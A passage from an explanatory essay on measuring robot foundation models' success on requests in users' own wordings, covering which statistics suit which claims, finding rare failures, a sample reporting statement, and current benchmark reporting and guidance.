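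Even hidden wordings go out of date as users and products change. When the company collects new requests, it should test the old robot on them too. If the old robot scores 70% on the old requests and 67% on the new ones, the new requests are about 3 points harder. A new robot that scores 75% on the new requests is then 8 points better than the old one, not the 5 points suggested by comparing 75% with 70%.

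### Match the statistic to the claim

The average suits claims about ordinary use, but other claims need other statistics.

| Claim | Statistic | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary requests succeed | Average weighted by use | A sample of users' requests or known frequencies |
| Nearly every wording works well | 5th percentile of success rates across wordings | Many repeats of each wording |
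| Rare wordings don't cause serious harm | Deliberate search for failures | Retests of every failure found |
| The product works with an instruction the developer writes | Success under the best wording | A retest on new tasks or scenes |

The International Network similarly recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

A low percentile can be misleading if testers try each wording only a few times. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time under every wording, and testers try each wording ten times. By chance, the robot will succeed seven times or fewer on about 7% of the wordings. The measured 5th percentile will then be about 70%, although the true rate is 90% for every wording. More repeats, or a statistical model that separates chance from real differences, would bring the figure closer to 90%.

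Ordinary sampling is also poor at finding rare, dangerous failures. If none of 1,000 user requests makes the robot do something dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a household that makes ten requests a day would see a dangerous action about once a month. A different approach is to search for instructions that make robots fail. In an early example, *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and Abhangi (2024) use a vision-language model to do this.

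A search for dangerous wordings can prove that one exists, but it can't show how often users will say it, and finding none doesn't prove that the robot is safe. The search can also give false alarms. If testers try 40 wordings ten times each, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time under all of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one wording will succeed six times or fewer. Testers should therefore retest each suspected failure and report how many wordings they tried.

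Developers can fairly base a claim about task success on the score from the best wording only if they control the instruction, as in software that sorts incoming emails with one fixed template.

### A model reporting statement

For the robot, a short statement could contain everything a buyer needs to interpret the score:

In simulation, the robot carried out 70% of requests in users' own words at the first attempt (95% interval for similar kitchen tasks, 62% to 78%), compared with 91% for the standard instructions for the same 40 tasks. Fifty adults who had never used the robot wrote the 1,000 requests after watching videos of the tasks. Raters found 60 requests ambiguous, and the robot succeeded on 72% of the others. In 200 repeated attempts, the outcome changed 16% of the time. When testers asked for a different task in the same scene, the robot did that task in 88% of attempts. It acted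 on the wrong object in 4% of attempts at users' requests. The requests have not been published, and the results do not cover physical robots, experienced users or languages other than English.

Readers can still use the headline score of 91% to compare the robot with older ones, and can also see that this score overstates success on users' requests by 21 points.

### What published results and official guidance include

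Current reports rarely contain this much detail. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It describes leaderboards and model cards (developers' summaries of a model) as listing a model, a benchmark and a score, which leaves no room for a range across wordings. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked some of the minimum information needed to reproduce the result. That information includes settings such as the prompt template and temperature, but the 96.5% figure doesn't show how often the template itself was missing.

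Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts may explain some of those differences, but so may other settings.

Some 2026 benchmarks, such as Humanity's First Exam, report results over several versions of a question. But Google's researchers designed the variants in Humanity's First Exam, so its score doesn't estimate success under users' own wording.

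Official guidance covers several of the eight steps but not the central one, testing several wordings of each question. The International Network's document, published in July 2026, recommends repeated trials, intervals, a record of prompt templates, and prompts that resemble real use. It suggests trying different prompts only to find one that brings out a model's abilities, which tends to produce a score for the best wording.

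NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft discusses sensitivity to prompts and warns that an analysis may not account for variation caused by prompt format. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to also recommend testing with equivalent rephrasings and reporting how much they change performance. NIST's separate statistical guidance treats questions as a sample, and evaluators could treat wordings the same way.

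### Cost, comparability and users who learn

In a simulator, testing many wordings takes no more compute than running one wording the same number of times. Kim and colleagues' whole study of seven models took about 194 GPU hours. About 70 of those went to π0.5, with five attempts at each of the 4,092 paraphrases. One attempt at each would have taken about 14 GPU hours and still covered every wording.

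The larger extra demand is on people's time, because somebody has to recruit participants, make the videos and rate the requests. That effort is reasonable before a company tells buyers how often its product works, but not for routine checks during development. A smaller team could collect ten requests per task instead of 25. If it covers the same 40 tasks, the 8-point margin will grow only a little, because most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

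The need to compare models is a stronger reason to keep the canonical score than to report it alone. Older results used the canonical wording, so a new model needs a score on that wording to be compared with them. But models can also be compared on a shared set of user requests. If two robots attempt the same requests in the same scenes, analysts can subtract one result from the other for each request. This makes the comparison more precise because hard requests and awkward scenes affect both robots. Watts and Cui compared their rewriting methods in this way.

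A harder objection to answer is that users learn which wordings work. Someone whose robot doesn't respond to "hot plate" may say "stove" next time, so an average over first requests can understate how well the robot works for experienced owners. Suppose 95% of wordings work on half of the company's tasks and 45% work on the other half, so the first-try success rate is 70%. If users try one more randomly chosen wording after a failure, about 85% will succeed within two tries. The gain would be larger if they learned from the failure and smaller if they only changed a word that made no difference.

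Users could easily learn some of the patterns Watts and Cui found. Specific everyday names worked better than general words such as "drink" or "thing", and "pepsi" did 39 points better than "soda". Other patterns would be much harder to discover. Adding a colour raised π0's success by 42 points for a black keyboard, a kind of object its training instructions never named, but lowered it by 22 points for a yellow plate, a familiar object. Watts and Cui's survey can't show how quickly people would learn these patterns, because the respondents never saw a robot act on their own requests.

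A company that wants credit for owners learning how to word their requests should measure that learning. It could let new owners use the robot for a week, record what they say, and report the success rate on first requests, within two tries and at the end of the week. The first-request rate would still matter where a single mistake could do serious harm, such as starting a fire, because rewording the request wouldn't undo it.
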